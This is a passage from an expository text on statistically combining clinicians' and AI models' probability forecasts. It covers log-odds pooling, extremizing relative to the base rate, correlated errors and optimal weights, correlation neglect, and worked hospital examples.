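If the clinician and the model have different evidence, each can give the hospital a separate reason to worry. The third rule therefore measures how far each source has moved from the base rate, and adds the two movements together. The base rate of 10% has log odds of −2.20. The clinician's number is 1.35 above that and the model's is 1.79 above it. Adding both to the base rate gives

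−2.20 + 1.35 + 1.79 = 0.94,

which is a probability of 72%. The surgeons should now operate.

Adding the two forecasts' log odds and subtracting the base rate's once gives the same result, −0.85 − 0.41 + 2.20 = 0.94. The subtraction avoids counting the base rate twice. This is Upco with its neutral point moved to the base rate.

The same two probabilities, 30% from a clinician and 40% from a model, can justify a combined probability of either 35% or 72%. Suppose both the clinician and the model are calibrated on a record of 10,000 past patients, 1,000 of whom had cancer. The clinician gave 30% to 1,800 patients, 540 of whom had cancer, and about 6% to the rest. The model gave 40% to 1,500 patients, 600 of whom had cancer, and about 5% to the rest.

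Suppose first that their evidence is independent, meaning that the clinician's rating is unrelated to the model's among patients with cancer, and also among patients without it. The model gave a probability of 40% to six in ten patients with cancer and one in ten without. So of the 540 patients with cancer whom the clinician put at 30%, the model put 324 at 40%. Of the 1,260 without cancer whom the clinician put at 30%, the model put 126 at 40%. Of the 450 patients given both numbers, 324, or 72%, had cancer.

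Now suppose that the clinician responds only to features of the scan that the model already uses, and does so somewhat erratically. The clinician says 30% for 86 in every 100 patients whom the model puts at 40%, and for 6 in every 100 of the others, whether or not they have cancer. As before, the clinician puts 1,800 patients at 30%, and 540 of them have cancer. But now 1,290 patients get both 40% from the model and 30% from the clinician, and 516 of them, or 40%, have cancer.

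The arithmetic in each rule is correct, but the rules assume different amounts of overlap between the clinician's evidence and the model's. Their separate records can't show which assumption is right, because each record is the same in both scenarios. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) likewise recommends, for experts in general, averaging their forecasts if their evidence is mostly the same and doing something closer to adding if it is mostly different.

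### Why the average of two calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Averaging has a further problem, and it affects even excellent forecasters. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated, provided that at least two of them get some weight. The average is also underconfident, meaning that it stays too close to the base rate. The imaginary record shows how this happens:

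| Clinician, model | Plain average | Share with cancer if the evidence is independent | Share with cancer if the clinician adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40% | 35% | 72% | 40% |
| 6%, 40% | 23% | 26% | 40% |
| 30%, 5% | 17% | 16% | 5% |
| 6%, 5% | 5% | 3% | 5% |

If the clinician and the model use independent evidence, the average of their probabilities is far too low when both are high and too high when both are low. If the clinician adds no information to the model's, the average is wrong mainly when the two disagree, because it gives weight to the clinician's probability, which the hospital should ignore.

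A short calculation shows why this must happen. If a forecast is calibrated, plotting outcomes (0 or 1) against it and fitting a straight line gives a slope of exactly 1, so when the forecast rises by ten points, the outcome rate does too. The slope is the forecast's covariance with the outcome divided by the forecast's variance, so these two quantities are equal for a calibrated forecast. Suppose two calibrated forecasts have variances V₁ and V₂, and let D be the average squared difference between them. Their plain average has a covariance with the outcome of (V₁ + V₂)/2 but a variance of only (V₁ + V₂)/2 − D/4, so its slope is greater than 1 unless the forecasts always agree. In the record above, the slope is about 1.8 if the evidence is independent and 1.2 if the clinician adds nothing.

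The average therefore becomes more underconfident as the two sources disagree more. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves a general version of this for forecasts of quantities as well as events.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, trace the problem to double counting. Each forecaster gives some weight to what everyone already knew, so averaging two forecasts counts that shared knowledge twice. Suppose the hospital's base rate comes from ten patients, one of whom had cancer. The clinician also knows of ten others, five with cancer, and so estimates 6/20, or 30%. The model's developers had the base-rate patients and a different ten, seven with cancer, which gives 8/20, or 40%. Someone with all the records would count 13 cancer cases among 30 patients, or 43%. The average of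 the two estimates is only 14/40, or 35%, because it counts the first ten patients twice.

The answer is 43% rather than 72% because both sources are estimating the same cancer rate, as the two surgeons were in the earlier example. Lichtendahl and colleagues derive a formula for this situation that adds weighted probabilities and subtracts part of the base rate. For the lung patient, it can give anything from 35% to 60%, depending on how much data each source has compared with the base rate.

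The theorem assumes calibrated forecasters, which is an important limit for anyone using gut estimates. People and models are often overconfident, with forecasts too far from the base rate. Averaging partly cancels this error by pulling the forecasts back toward the base rate. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites work by Stephen Hora showing that the average can then be better calibrated than the individual forecasts. This may be one reason plain averages so often do well in practice.

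### Extremizing, and the question of where the middle is

Extremizing means pushing an average probability away from 0.5 to correct its underconfidence. A common method multiplies the average log odds by a factor *a* greater than 1. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a rule with a single adjustable parameter on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. The rule was more accurate than several widely used alternatives. Factors between about 1.2 and 3.9 worked best.

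*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains why moving an average away from 50% helps. One reason is that probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. Someone who believes the probability is 3% can easily err upwards by ten points but can't err downwards by more than three, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Averaging log odds largely avoids this. The other reason applies to every kind of average. Each forecaster knows that they lack some of the available information and sensibly stays closer to 50%, but the group as a whole has more of that information than any one member.

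For the lung patient, however, the usual method lowers the probability when it should raise it. The average log odds are −0.63, or 35%, and multiplying by 1.5 gives −0.94, or 28%. The method moves probabilities away from 50%, so it lowers the 35% and moves the patient away from surgery, even though both forecasts are well above the base rate. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) points out the same mistake. In a region where it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast of 30% means that rain is more likely than usual, so a correction for underconfidence should raise it.

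The remedy is to multiply the average's distance from the base rate by a factor. Here the average of the two forecasts is 1.57 above the base rate in log odds. A factor of 1 leaves it at 35%, a factor of 1.5 gives −2.20 + 1.5 × 1.57 = 0.16, or 54%, and a factor of 2 gives 72%, the same as the independent-evidence rule. Factors between 1 and 2 allow for partial overlap in the evidence behind the two forecasts, with more overlap calling for a smaller factor. The surgeons' decision changes at a factor of about 1.4.

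This also shows why a factor from the geopolitical study shouldn't be used for a pair of sources. A large crowd can have far more unshared information. For two calibrated sources, a factor of 2 already treats all their evidence as independent, and 3.9 would put the lung patient at 98%.

Extremizing improves an average when the sources know different things and are not already overconfident, but it does harm when they share much of their information. In an example from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two experts who started with no idea of the default rate forecast whether a loan will default. Both have seen loan C default. The first has also seen loan A default, and the second has seen loan B repaid. Their forecasts are 75% and 50%, which average 62.5%. Someone who knew about all three loans would put the chance at 60%. The average is too high because it counts loan C twice, and extremizing would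 raise it further.

*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that extremizing a combined forecast slightly is more likely to improve it than to worsen it, though extremizing does not always help. The model behind this result treats 50% as the middle, so the result is weak evidence for extremizing forecasts of rare diseases. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the concern that the extremizing factor is one more number for the analyst to choose. If they choose it after seeing which value would have worked best, the rule will look better than it is.

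### Can general principles choose the rule?

Another approach is to list the properties that any good pooling rule should have and work out which rules have them. Statisticians had produced a large literature of this kind by 1986, when Genest and Zidek published the classic review, *Combining Probability Distributions*.

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains the best-known result, which supports the weighted average. The result requires that the combined probability of an event depend only on the individual probabilities of that event, and that if everyone assigns the same probabilities, the group adopt them. When there are more than two possible states of the world, only weighted averages meet both requirements.

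When exactly one of several events will happen, averaging the log odds for each event separately can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, each of three experts gives 50% to a different one of three events and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Geometric pooling, the closest rule that avoids this, takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each event and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so each event gets a third. But the combined probability of one diagnosis can then depend on how the experts divided the remaining probability among the others.

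Geometric pooling has the advantage that, when new evidence arrives that everyone can see, updating both forecasts before combining them gives the same result as combining them first and then updating. With a plain average, the order can change the result. Suppose two forecasts put the probability of cancer at 1% and 69%, and a blood test then doubles the odds. Updating first would give 42%, while averaging first would give 52%. If the hospital operated only when the probability was above 50%, the order of the calculation would determine whether the patient had surgery.

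The case for the weighted average is weaker for the lung patient because there are only two possible answers, cancer or no cancer. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and log-odds averages add up correctly. The requirement to preserve unanimity is also doubtful, since two people who each reach 30% from separate evidence should together go higher. Dietrich and List conclude that weighted averages can be justified as a fair compromise between people, but not as the best use of their evidence. For that purpose they recommend geometric pooling when opinions rest on shared information, and multiplication when they rest on private information. The hospital should choose a formula by how well it uses the evidence, because the patient needs an accurate probability and fairness to the model doesn't matter. That choice depends on how much the human's information overlaps with the model's. Elkin and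 Pettigrew (2025) survey the field again in *Opinion Pooling* and find no single rule that works for every occasion.

### Letting past cases set the weights

A hospital with a joint track record doesn't have to guess the overlap. It can fit a logistic regression, as Wong and colleagues did for surgical risk:

combined log odds = b₀ + b₁ × clinician's log odds + b₂ × model's log odds.

The software chooses the three coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most likely. All the rules above that use log odds are special cases with fixed coefficients:

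| Rule | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ | Lung patient | Operate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of log odds | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 35% | No |
| Extremized away from 50%, factor 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 28% | No |
| Extremized away from the base rate, factor 1.5 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 54% | Yes |
| Independent evidence | 2.20 | 1 | 1 | 72% | Yes |

If the clinician adds no information beyond the model's, the fitted b₁ will be close to zero. If the clinician and the model draw on independent evidence and both are calibrated, b₁ and b₂ will be close to 1. The regression also corrects some consistent errors. A clinician who consistently exaggerates gets a smaller coefficient, and if the probabilities are too high overall, b₀ will be lower.

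The formula's coefficients can be badly wrong when they are based on few cancers, and at a base rate of 10%, a record of 200 patients contains only about 20. The formula also assumes that a given change in one source's log odds has the same effect whatever the other source's number is. The coefficients describe one clinician or group of clinicians working alongside one version of the model.

The record must also contain only cases that the model was not trained on. A model usually predicts its training cases better than new ones, so the regression would give it too much weight. Lichtendahl and colleagues avoided this when they combined three machine-learning models to predict defaults on about a million home loans and defects in about 73,000 used cars. They divided the data into ten parts, trained the models on nine and collected their forecasts for the tenth, then repeated this with each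 of the other parts left out in turn. They fitted and tested their combining formula on those forecasts. A hospital can do much the same with its own records, although it will have far fewer cases.

### When the human gives only a verdict

Many clinicians look at the scan and say "malignant" or "benign" without ever stating a probability. A word can't be averaged with a percentage, and replacing "malignant" with 100% would treat the clinician as infallible.

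Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) solve this in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. A confusion matrix is a table that sets a person's past verdicts against the truth. Suppose the clinician's last 1,000 nodules look like this:

| | Actually malignant | Actually benign |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician said "malignant" | 54 | 126 |
| Clinician said "benign" | 46 | 774 |
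| Total | 100 | 900 |

The clinician said "malignant" for 54% of the malignant nodules and 14% of the benign ones. The method multiplies the model's probability of each answer by the matching percentage, and rescales. For a new patient whom the model puts at 40%, a verdict of "malignant" gives

(0.54 × 0.40) / (0.54 × 0.40 + 0.14 × 0.60) = 0.216 / 0.300 = 72%.

This matches the earlier result because only 54 of the 180 "malignant" verdicts in this table were correct, which makes a "malignant" verdict equivalent to an estimate of 30%. If the clinician had said "benign", the percentages would have been 46% and 86%, and the patient's risk would have been 26%. There is no base rate to subtract this time because the clinician's percentages are calculated separately for malignant and benign nodules, so only the model's probability includes the base rate.

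With this table and the 50% threshold, the clinician's verdict determines whether the surgeons operate when the model's probability is between about 21% and 65%. Outside that range, the decision is the same whatever the clinician says. An overconfident model would give probabilities outside the range too often, so the clinician's verdict would make no difference in too many cases. Kerrigan and colleagues guard against this by first recalibrating the model with a single parameter that makes all its probabilities more or less extreme.

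The researchers tested the method on photographs that volunteers had sorted into categories such as "dog" and "bear". On one set of distorted images, the volunteers were wrong 10.0% of the time, the model 11.1%, and the combination 6.6%. On a set of small, clear images, the volunteers were wrong 4.6% of the time, the model 6.1%, and the combination 2.9%. When the researchers kept only the model's top answer and discarded its probabilities, the combination did much worse, and on the clear images it no longer beat both the volunteers and the model. When two answers conflict and neither comes with a probability, there is little to show which is less reliable.

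The combination could beat both sources after only ten labelled examples, even though the table for ten categories has 100 cells. This was possible because the method started by assuming that the person was about as accurate as the model had been on its training data, with mistakes spread evenly over the wrong answers. But ten cases would show very little about a clinician who misses one particular kind of tumour. Logistic regression sometimes had slightly lower error rates, but it needed far more examples.

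A verdict also leaves out how sure the clinician was, so the table gives the same percentages for "malignant" whether the clinician was nearly certain or almost said "benign".

The main assumption is again that, once the truth is known, the clinician's verdict has no further relation to the model's probability. Kerrigan and colleagues found only a weak relation in their image data. But Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, show that the method counts the same evidence twice when the person and the model rely on the same features. If the model already made perfect use of those features, adding any informative verdict based on them would make its probabilities worse. They tested this on images of skin lesions, using other models to simulate the human. When the simulated human knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location,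 the best-calibrated image model gave the best combination. But the worst-calibrated version gave the most accurate combination when the simulated human was a copy of the image model.

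## Shared information and correlated errors

Whether to average two forecasts or add up their evidence depends on what the two sides have in common. Two measures of this are overlap and error correlation. Overlap is the share of one side's information that the other side already has. If a model uses nine facts about a patient and the clinician knows three of them, the clinician has a third of the model's information. Error correlation is the degree to which the human and the model err in the same direction on the same cases. It runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 the two sides' errors have no linear relationship.

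Shared information tends to produce correlated errors. For example, a mislabelled blood sample misleads everyone who relies on it. But errors can also be correlated when the person and the model use different information. If a hospital underestimated a risk, a clinician who trained there and a model that learned from its diagnoses may both underestimate it too, even if the clinician examines the patient and the model uses only the laboratory results. Shared information doesn't always lead to the same errors, either, since two people who read the same scan can make quite different ones.

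Agreement is a poor guide to whether two forecasters share information or make correlated errors, since two good forecasters agree on most cases because both are right. Records that Campagner and colleagues gathered from seven clinical studies, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, illustrate this. In one study, orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays were wrong in 61 of 288 readings and the AI in 64. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 61 × 64 / 288 = 13.6 readings, and both were in fact wrong in 14.

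| Study | Agreed | Both wrong | Expected if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 66% | 14 | 14 |
| Inflammatory lesions of the bowel | 79% | 463 | 191 |
| Colorectal lesions | 76% | 1,371 | 663 |

In the two bowel studies, the clinicians and the AI were wrong together more than twice as often as expected by chance. Some of this may come from cases that are hard for anyone. The X-ray figures are weak evidence of independence because they cover only 12 images. The AI in the inflammatory-lesion study was simulated, so its mistakes are weak evidence about real models. Correlated errors reduce the gain from combining human and AI judgments but don't always eliminate it. Campagner and colleagues found complementarity in the colorectal study, which used a real AI tool.

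### The best weight for two estimates

The effect of correlated errors is easiest to calculate when both sides estimate a quantity. Suppose a surgeon and a model each estimate how many minutes an operation will take. Neither is too high or too low on average. The surgeon's errors have a standard deviation σH of 12 minutes and the model's have a standard deviation σM of 8 minutes, and ρ is the correlation between them. If the surgeon's estimate gets weight w and the model's gets 1 − w, the mean squared error of the combination is

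w²σH² + (1 − w)²σM² + 2w(1 − w)ρσHσM.

Independent errors partly cancel. The last term is the part that doesn't cancel when the errors are correlated. The best w is where the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

w = (σM² − ρσHσM) / (σH² + σM² − 2ρσHσM).

John Bates and Clive Granger proposed weights of this kind in 1969. If the errors are uncorrelated, the surgeon gets 31% of the weight and the combined error is 6.7 minutes, compared with 8 for the model alone, even though the surgeon's errors are 50% larger than the model's. At ρ = 0.5, the surgeon's weight is 14% and the combined error is 7.9 minutes, hardly better than the model alone. In general, the less accurate source should get positive weight only while ρ is below the smaller error divided by the larger, so the surgeon's weight reaches zero at 8/12, or about 0.67.

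A plain average stops helping at a much lower correlation. Its mean squared error is 52 + 48ρ, against 64 for the model alone, so it beats the model only when ρ is below 0.25.

When ρ is above 0.67, the formula gives the surgeon a negative weight. At ρ = 0.8 the weight is −24%, so if the surgeon estimates 100 minutes and the model 90, the combined estimate is about 88. A negative weight can make sense. If the same things mislead both the surgeon and the model, but mislead the surgeon more, a surgeon's estimate above the model's is a sign that the model's is also too high. But a small error in estimating ρ can make this correction harmful. *Forecast combinations* cites comparisons in which regressions that did not allow negative weights did at least as well as the plain average and better than other regressions.

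*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) traces the correlation to shared cues. It assumes that each cue equals the true value plus its own independent error, and that each side averages the cues it has. If each cue is typically off by 24 minutes, and the surgeon has four cues and the model has nine, then the surgeon's typical error is 24/√4 = 12 minutes and the model's is 24/√9 = 8 minutes. The correlation between their errors is the number of cues they share divided by √(4 × 9), or 6.

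| Shared cues | ρ | Best weight on surgeon | Error with best weight | Error of plain average | Error if they pooled the cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 31% | 6.7 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 27% | 7.1 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 22% | 7.5 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 14% | 7.9 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0% | 8.0 | 9.2 | 8.0 |

The surgeon's weight reaches zero when the model has all four of the surgeon's cues. The model then has 100% of the surgeon's information, but the surgeon has only 44% of the model's, so an overlap figure means little unless it specifies whose information it describes. The last column gives the error if we knew both sets of cues and counted each cue once. With three shared cues, that error is 7.6 minutes, compared with 7.9 for the best weighting of the two estimates alone. The difference is the error added by not knowing the reasons behind the estimates. It disappears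 when the surgeon and the model share no cues or when one has all of the other's.

The formula's weights add up to 1, so it doesn't suit calibrated probabilities like the lung patient's, where the right answer could be higher or lower than both forecasts. But correlated errors lower the less accurate forecast's coefficient in a log-odds regression too.

### Estimating the correlation

Calculating the best weight requires an accurate estimate of ρ. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the hospital has a record of 50 operations, its estimate could easily be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.68. Over that range, the formula would give the surgeon a weight from 25% down to slightly below zero.

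Forecasters have often run into this problem. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports that the "optimal" weights perform poorly in practice and links this to the forecast combination puzzle, James Stock and Mark Watson's name for the repeated finding that simple combinations beat sophisticated ones. *Forecast combinations* reports large comparisons in which weights that ignored correlations did better than weights designed to account for them.

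Ignoring the correlation means weighting each source by one over its squared error, which gives the surgeon 31% whatever ρ is. If ρ is really 0.5, the combined error is 8.05 minutes, against 7.86 with the best weight and 8.7 with a plain average. The shortcut therefore adds little error compared with the best weight, and a poor estimate of ρ could easily add more. But 8.05 is slightly worse than the model alone, so the puzzle doesn't show that a hospital can safely combine any two forecasts without checking how their errors are related.

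Much of the evidence for the puzzle also comes from economic forecasting, where records are short and there may be many forecasts to weigh. A hospital with two sources and several thousand cases has a much easier task. If its record were shorter, it could use a method Clemen and Winkler proposed in 1986, which blends the recorded pattern of errors with a prior guess and gives the record more weight as it grows.

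### When a weaker human helps a stronger model

Kerrigan and colleagues assumed that the human's verdict is unrelated to the model's output once the true answer is known. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), estimated the relation instead.

The study used 1,200 photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as chair, oven and bear, each distorted at four levels to make 4,800 images. 145 people made 28,997 classifications and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks, retrained to different degrees on distorted images, gave a probability for every category.

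Their statistical model assigns the person and the network each a hidden score for every category of an image. The correct category tends to have a higher score than the wrong ones, and a more accurate classifier has a larger gap relative to the noise. For each category, the noise in the person's score and the noise in the network's score have a correlation ρ. The network's probabilities come directly from its scores, while the person reports only one category, chosen with some randomness, and a confidence rating. The researchers fitted the model to images with known answers. For a new image, the fitted model uses the person's answer and confidence rating and the network's probabilities to calculate the chance that each category is correct.

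The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. These figures control for the true category, so they don't merely reflect how often the classifiers are right. The same pattern appears in individual images. For some images, all six people who saw them answered correctly and confidently, but at most one of the five networks was right. Other images fooled nearly all the people but at most one of the networks.

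A second opinion of a different kind can therefore help more than a more accurate one. Steyvers and colleagues count a person and a network as complementary only if together they beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. In their analysis, a higher correlation ρ between person and network lowers the pair's accuracy only while ρ is below the weaker side's gap divided by the stronger side's. When ρ equals that ratio, the pair is as accurate as its stronger member. The surgeon received zero weight at this same threshold, 8/12.

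The predictions used a correlation of 0.33 between person and network and 0.71 between two networks. Under the formula, a person weaker than the network still adds useful evidence if their gap is more than 33% of the network's. But to be a better partner than a second network, the person needs a gap about 72% as large. In 320 comparisons across different levels of distortion, retraining and pairs of networks, human-network pairs did best mainly when the human and the network were similarly accurate. AlexNet, the weakest partner, did not always improve a person's answers as much as a second person would have.

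Confidence reports from both the human and the network also improved accuracy. On the most distorted images, the full method was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 73.8% without the human ratings and 70.1% without the network's probabilities. The human ratings helped even though they used only a three-point scale and came with no account of what the person had seen.

The study is weaker evidence of how large ρ is likely to be in a clinic, because people learn to recognise bears and ovens differently from a network trained on labelled photographs. A radiologist and a model trained on radiologists' diagnoses could be considerably more alike.

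### Correlation neglect

A formula can use a measured correlation, but a clinician who looks at the model's output has to judge the correlation unaided. Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence.

An example from Amin and colleagues shows how large the mistake can be. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a model each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. A single flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. If the two flags are independent, both together raise it to 83.1%. But if the model only repeats what the doctor has already noticed, the probability stays at 6.5%, while a doctor who neglects the correlation still believes it is 83.1%.

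The same example shows why how accurate a model is on its own can be a poor measure of its value as an assistant. If doctors treat only when the disease is likely, neither flag alone would lead to treatment, so each is nearly worthless, but two independent flags together are very valuable. Similarly, a model that reads an X-ray as well as an expert may be valuable to a novice but nearly worthless to the expert.

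Amin and colleagues divide the effect of showing someone a model's output into two parts:

gain from assistance = marginal value of the model's information − cost of misusing it.

The marginal value of the model's output is how much it would reduce the loss of someone who used it perfectly. With squared error, misuse increases the loss by the average squared distance between the person's actual answer and the perfect user's answer. This added loss can be subtracted directly from the marginal value because the perfect user's remaining error is uncorrelated with anything that can be calculated from the two signals. If the added loss is larger than the marginal value, the person would have done better without the model.

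They then work out the result for a person who neglects correlation but is otherwise faultless. The person knows how reliable each source is and weights it by its precision, which is one divided by its squared error. Let m be the model's precision, λ the share of the model's cues that the person already has, and T the total precision of the prior knowledge, the person and the model. The person's expected loss is

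1/T + 2λm/T².

The first term would be the whole loss if the sources were independent, and the second is the loss added by their overlap. The table applies this formula with the precision of the person and of the prior knowledge both set to 1, and lower numbers are better.

| Model's precision | Person alone | Model alone | With model, 45% overlap | With model, 67% overlap | With model, 85% overlap |
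|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.479 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| 1.15 | 0.500 | 0.465 | 0.422 | 0.473 | 0.514 |

Even a weak model helps when the person already has less than half of its cues. The person still counts some evidence twice, but the new evidence helps more than the double counting hurts. The assisted person also beats the model alone until the model becomes much stronger. At 45% overlap, this happens at a model precision of about 1.55.

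At 67% overlap, a weak model does harm. With a model whose precision is 0.40, a perfect user would reduce the loss from 0.500 to 0.487, but a person who neglects the correlation increases it to 0.510, because the misuse adds 0.023 and the information removes only 0.013. Assistance starts to help this person when the model's precision reaches 0.68. From there to 1.10, the assisted person does better than either the person or the model alone, and beyond 1.10 the model does better by itself.

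At 85% overlap, the assisted person never performs best. It is better to use either the person or the model alone, whichever is stronger. In this example, that pattern begins at 75% overlap. The threshold is higher when the person's own evidence is strong relative to the prior knowledge.

Amin and colleagues conclude that if models keep improving and people don't learn to use them better, the model alone will eventually outperform the person and model together, at any level of overlap. This conclusion depends on how the person combines the two judgments. In the same mathematical model, someone who knows the overlap and allows for it always gains from a model that adds any new information, and never does better by handing over the decision. A formula fitted to a joint track record can come close to this performance, so the result is not an argument against pooling.

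Amin and colleagues argue that overlap usually won't shrink as models get better and use more information than people do. Suppose clinicians already know 60% of what a patient's electronic record contains. Whether a model picks up few cues from the record or many, the clinician will already know about 60% of them. Overlap changes when the model gains access to something new, such as a camera at the bedside, or when clinicians change what they look at. The argument depends on models picking up cues more or less at random. A model that learns from experts' diagnoses might first find the cues experts use most, so its overlap would start high. Amin and colleagues suggest instead training models to predict what people miss.

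The prevalence of correlation neglect is a separate question. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann found it in laboratory experiments, and economists have since reported it in radiologists. But people can misuse advice in other ways, such as by ignoring it, and the thresholds in the table would not apply in those cases.

### When nobody knows how good the model is

All these calculations require knowing how the model's forecasts relate to the truth. A scientist can have a language model predict the results of 100 experiments in an afternoon and compare the predictions with their own, but finding out how accurate the predictions are means running the experiments, which could take years. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask whether a person without that knowledge can still find a rule for using the model's forecast that is certain to beat ignoring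 it, whatever the model's quality is within some plausible range.

Suppose the model's forecast is higher than the scientist would have expected given their own forecast. The scientist should raise their estimate if this is because the true value is higher than they thought. But the same upward error may have affected both forecasts, which would be a reason to lower the estimate. The scientist can't tell whether to raise or lower it without knowing which effect is stronger.

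Byun and Wilder find exactly when moving toward the model is safe. Let δ be the lowest plausible covariance between the model's forecast and the truth, and γ the highest plausible covariance between the two sides' errors. Let R² be the share of the variation in the truth that the scientist's own forecast already explains. If all the quantities are normally distributed, a positive weight on the model is certain to help if and only if

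γ < δ(1 − R²).

The right side is the least information the model can be expected to provide about what the scientist has missed, and the left side is the most that shared error could mislead the scientist. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, γ is zero or less, and the scientist only needs to believe that the model is somewhat informative.

Suppose that the truth and the model's forecast each have a variance of 1, that δ is 0.3, and that the scientist explains half of the variation. Using the model is safe if γ is below 0.15. If γ is zero, mean squared error is guaranteed to fall by at least 0.0225, from 0.5. If γ is 0.1, the guaranteed reduction is only 0.0025. If the scientist instead explains 80% of the variation, γ must be below 0.06. Byun and Wilder derive a similar condition for yes-or-no choices, such as whether to fund an experiment. Their rule for these choices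 overrides the human only if doing so is better even in the worst plausible case.

Positively correlated errors are a much smaller obstacle once someone has measured them. Byun and Wilder also show that if the full relationship is known, the model's forecast improves the estimate whenever it contains useful information that the human's forecast lacks. The surgeon with a correlation of 0.5 was an example.

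They then measured the correlation in two sets of real forecasts. The first set compared 7,383 human forecasts on 181 questions about future events, taken from ForecastBench, with forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5. The correlation between the human and model errors was 0.96. In the second set, people and the smaller GPT-5-mini predicted the size of each effect in 43 social science survey experiments, and the correlation was 0.22.

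The correlation of 0.96 is weak evidence of shared information. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, coded 0 or 1, so both errors contain the same outcome. Both forecasts are too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't. Suppose two people ignore the questions and independently pick random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If half the events happen, their errors also have a correlation of 0.96. A fairer test would compare the forecasts separately among events that happened and events that didn't.

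The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice the 0.25 that anyone could get by always answering 50%. GPT-5's error was 0.451, but it fell to 0.216 when the researchers told it to give an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. We would expect these results if many of the outcomes or forecasts had been coded the wrong way round.

The survey experiments are better evidence, though there are only 43 of them. Byun and Wilder first recalibrated the human forecasts, which then had a mean squared error of 0.00524. A cautious combination with GPT-5-mini's ordinary forecasts reduced this error by about 3%. When they asked the model for contrarian forecasts, the error correlation fell to −0.34 and the reduction grew to about 6%, although the model's own forecasts became less accurate. But this was the only one of 12 prompt-dataset pairs with a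 negative correlation, so prompting a model to forecast differently is not a dependable way to get independent errors.

A correlation measured on one kind of question may also not hold for another. Byun and Wilder fitted a formula for combining the human and model forecasts to data from all but one topic, then tested it on the remaining topic. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, its mean squared error was about six times that of a formula fitted to the same topic. For experiments on transgender rights, the two formulas performed almost equally well, and for ForecastBench questions about prices, the formula from other topics did better. A hospital that has measured the error correlation for planned operations would have to measure it again for emergencies.

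## Why two calibrated forecasters can still combine badly

A hospital can check whether the human and the model are each calibrated from their separate records, without measuring how their errors are related. But even when both are calibrated, combining their probabilities with a reasonable-looking formula can lead to worse decisions than either would have made alone.

Suppose a doctor and a model each estimate the chance that a patient has some disease. Both only ever give 20% or 60%. The hospital treats patients whose chance is above 50%, so 60% amounts to a verdict of "ill" and 20% to a verdict of "healthy". The results for 100 patients are:

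| Doctor | Model | Patients | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 15 | 15 |
| 20% | 60% | 15 | 15 |
| 60% | 60% | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 60 | 0 |

The doctor gives 25 patients a 60% chance of being ill, and 15 of them are. The doctor gives another 75 patients a 20% chance, and 15 of them are ill. Both percentages match the outcomes, so the doctor is calibrated. The doctor judges the first group ill and the second group well, which is right for 15 of the 25 and 60 of the 75, or 75 patients in all. The model's totals are the same.

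If the hospital averages the two numbers, it leaves all 30 ill patients untreated, because the doctor and the model disagree about each of them and the average is 40%. It also treats the 10 healthy people whom both put at 60%. It is right about only the 60 patients whom both put at 20%, whereas treating nobody would be right for 70. Following the more confident side gives the same 60, because 20% is further from 50% than 60% is. Someone who knew the joint pattern would treat exactly the patients on whom the two sides disagree, and would be right about all 100.

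As with the two coins, the pattern requires only that one side's fact reverse what the other's implies. For example, the disease might show on examination or in the blood but not both, while a harmless condition produces both signs.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The hospital would have done better to treat whenever either number was above 50%, which would have been right 90 times. But the same rule would do worse than averaging at another hospital with 75 patients. For 40 of them, one side gives 60% and the other gives 20%, with each side giving the higher number 20 times, and all 40 are healthy. For 30, both sides give 60%, and all are ill. For the last 5, both give 20%, and all are ill. Both sides are again calibrated, and each is right 50 times. Treating whenever either number is above 50% is right only 30 times here, while averaging is right 70 times.

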